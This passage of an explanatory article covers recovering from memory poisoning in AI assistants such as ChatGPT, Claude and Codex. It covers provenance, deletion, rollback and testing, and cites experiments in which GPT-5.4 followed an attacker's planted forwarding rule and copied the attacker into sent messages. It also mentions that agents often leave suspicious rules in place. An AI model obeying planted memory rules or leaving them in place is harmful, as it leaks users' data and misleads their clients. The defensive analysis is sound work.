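The next step is to find out where the entry came from. ChatGPT's source list can include a past chat, a file or a connected email, though it may not show everything that shaped an answer. Codex stores supporting evidence from earlier sessions alongside its memories. A company that uses Claude has less information, because its audit logs don't record members' edits to their memories.

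Deleting a malicious memory is rarely enough. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where the information first appeared, and to check archived chats, files and connected apps as well. If the attacker's email stays in a connected mailbox, ChatGPT may be able to use it again. Turning memory off and on doesn't help either, because ChatGPT can create new memories from chats that remain in the history. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a conversation can leave behind the memories saved from it, although the older version of Claude's memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, removes them too.

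Planted content may also have spread to other entries, and the user can't count on the agent to clean up, because an agent that spots a suspicious rule often leaves it in place. Once the user removes something, the memory system has to stop using it, but an old summary or search index could still contain the text. OpenAI warns that deletions in ChatGPT can take time to propagate. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) studies whether memory systems enforce users' removals.

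Restoring a version from before the attack removes every copy at once. Developers can do this with memory files under version control, and ChatGPT offers a version history for saved memories on some plans. But an agent that saves ten memories a day would lose about 200 by going back three weeks. To remove only the entries that derive from the attacker's email, the system needs a record of what each entry was based on. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* concludes that developers have to build provenance and versioning into storage, and can't add this protection only at retrieval or at the moment of action.

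There is little evidence on how well these defences work. Pulipaka and colleagues list deletion, correction, user review and provenance-aware editing as defences they did not test systematically. Cleaning the memory also doesn't recall the invoices already sent, so the user has to check every invoice sent since the email arrived and tell the affected clients.

A test after an attack should repeat the action that caused the harm. In Leong's experiments, GPT-5.4 had the attacker's forwarding rule in memory in all 40 runs but leaked nothing when the user asked for a draft. When the user supplied the text and asked the agent to send it, GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in all 20 runs.
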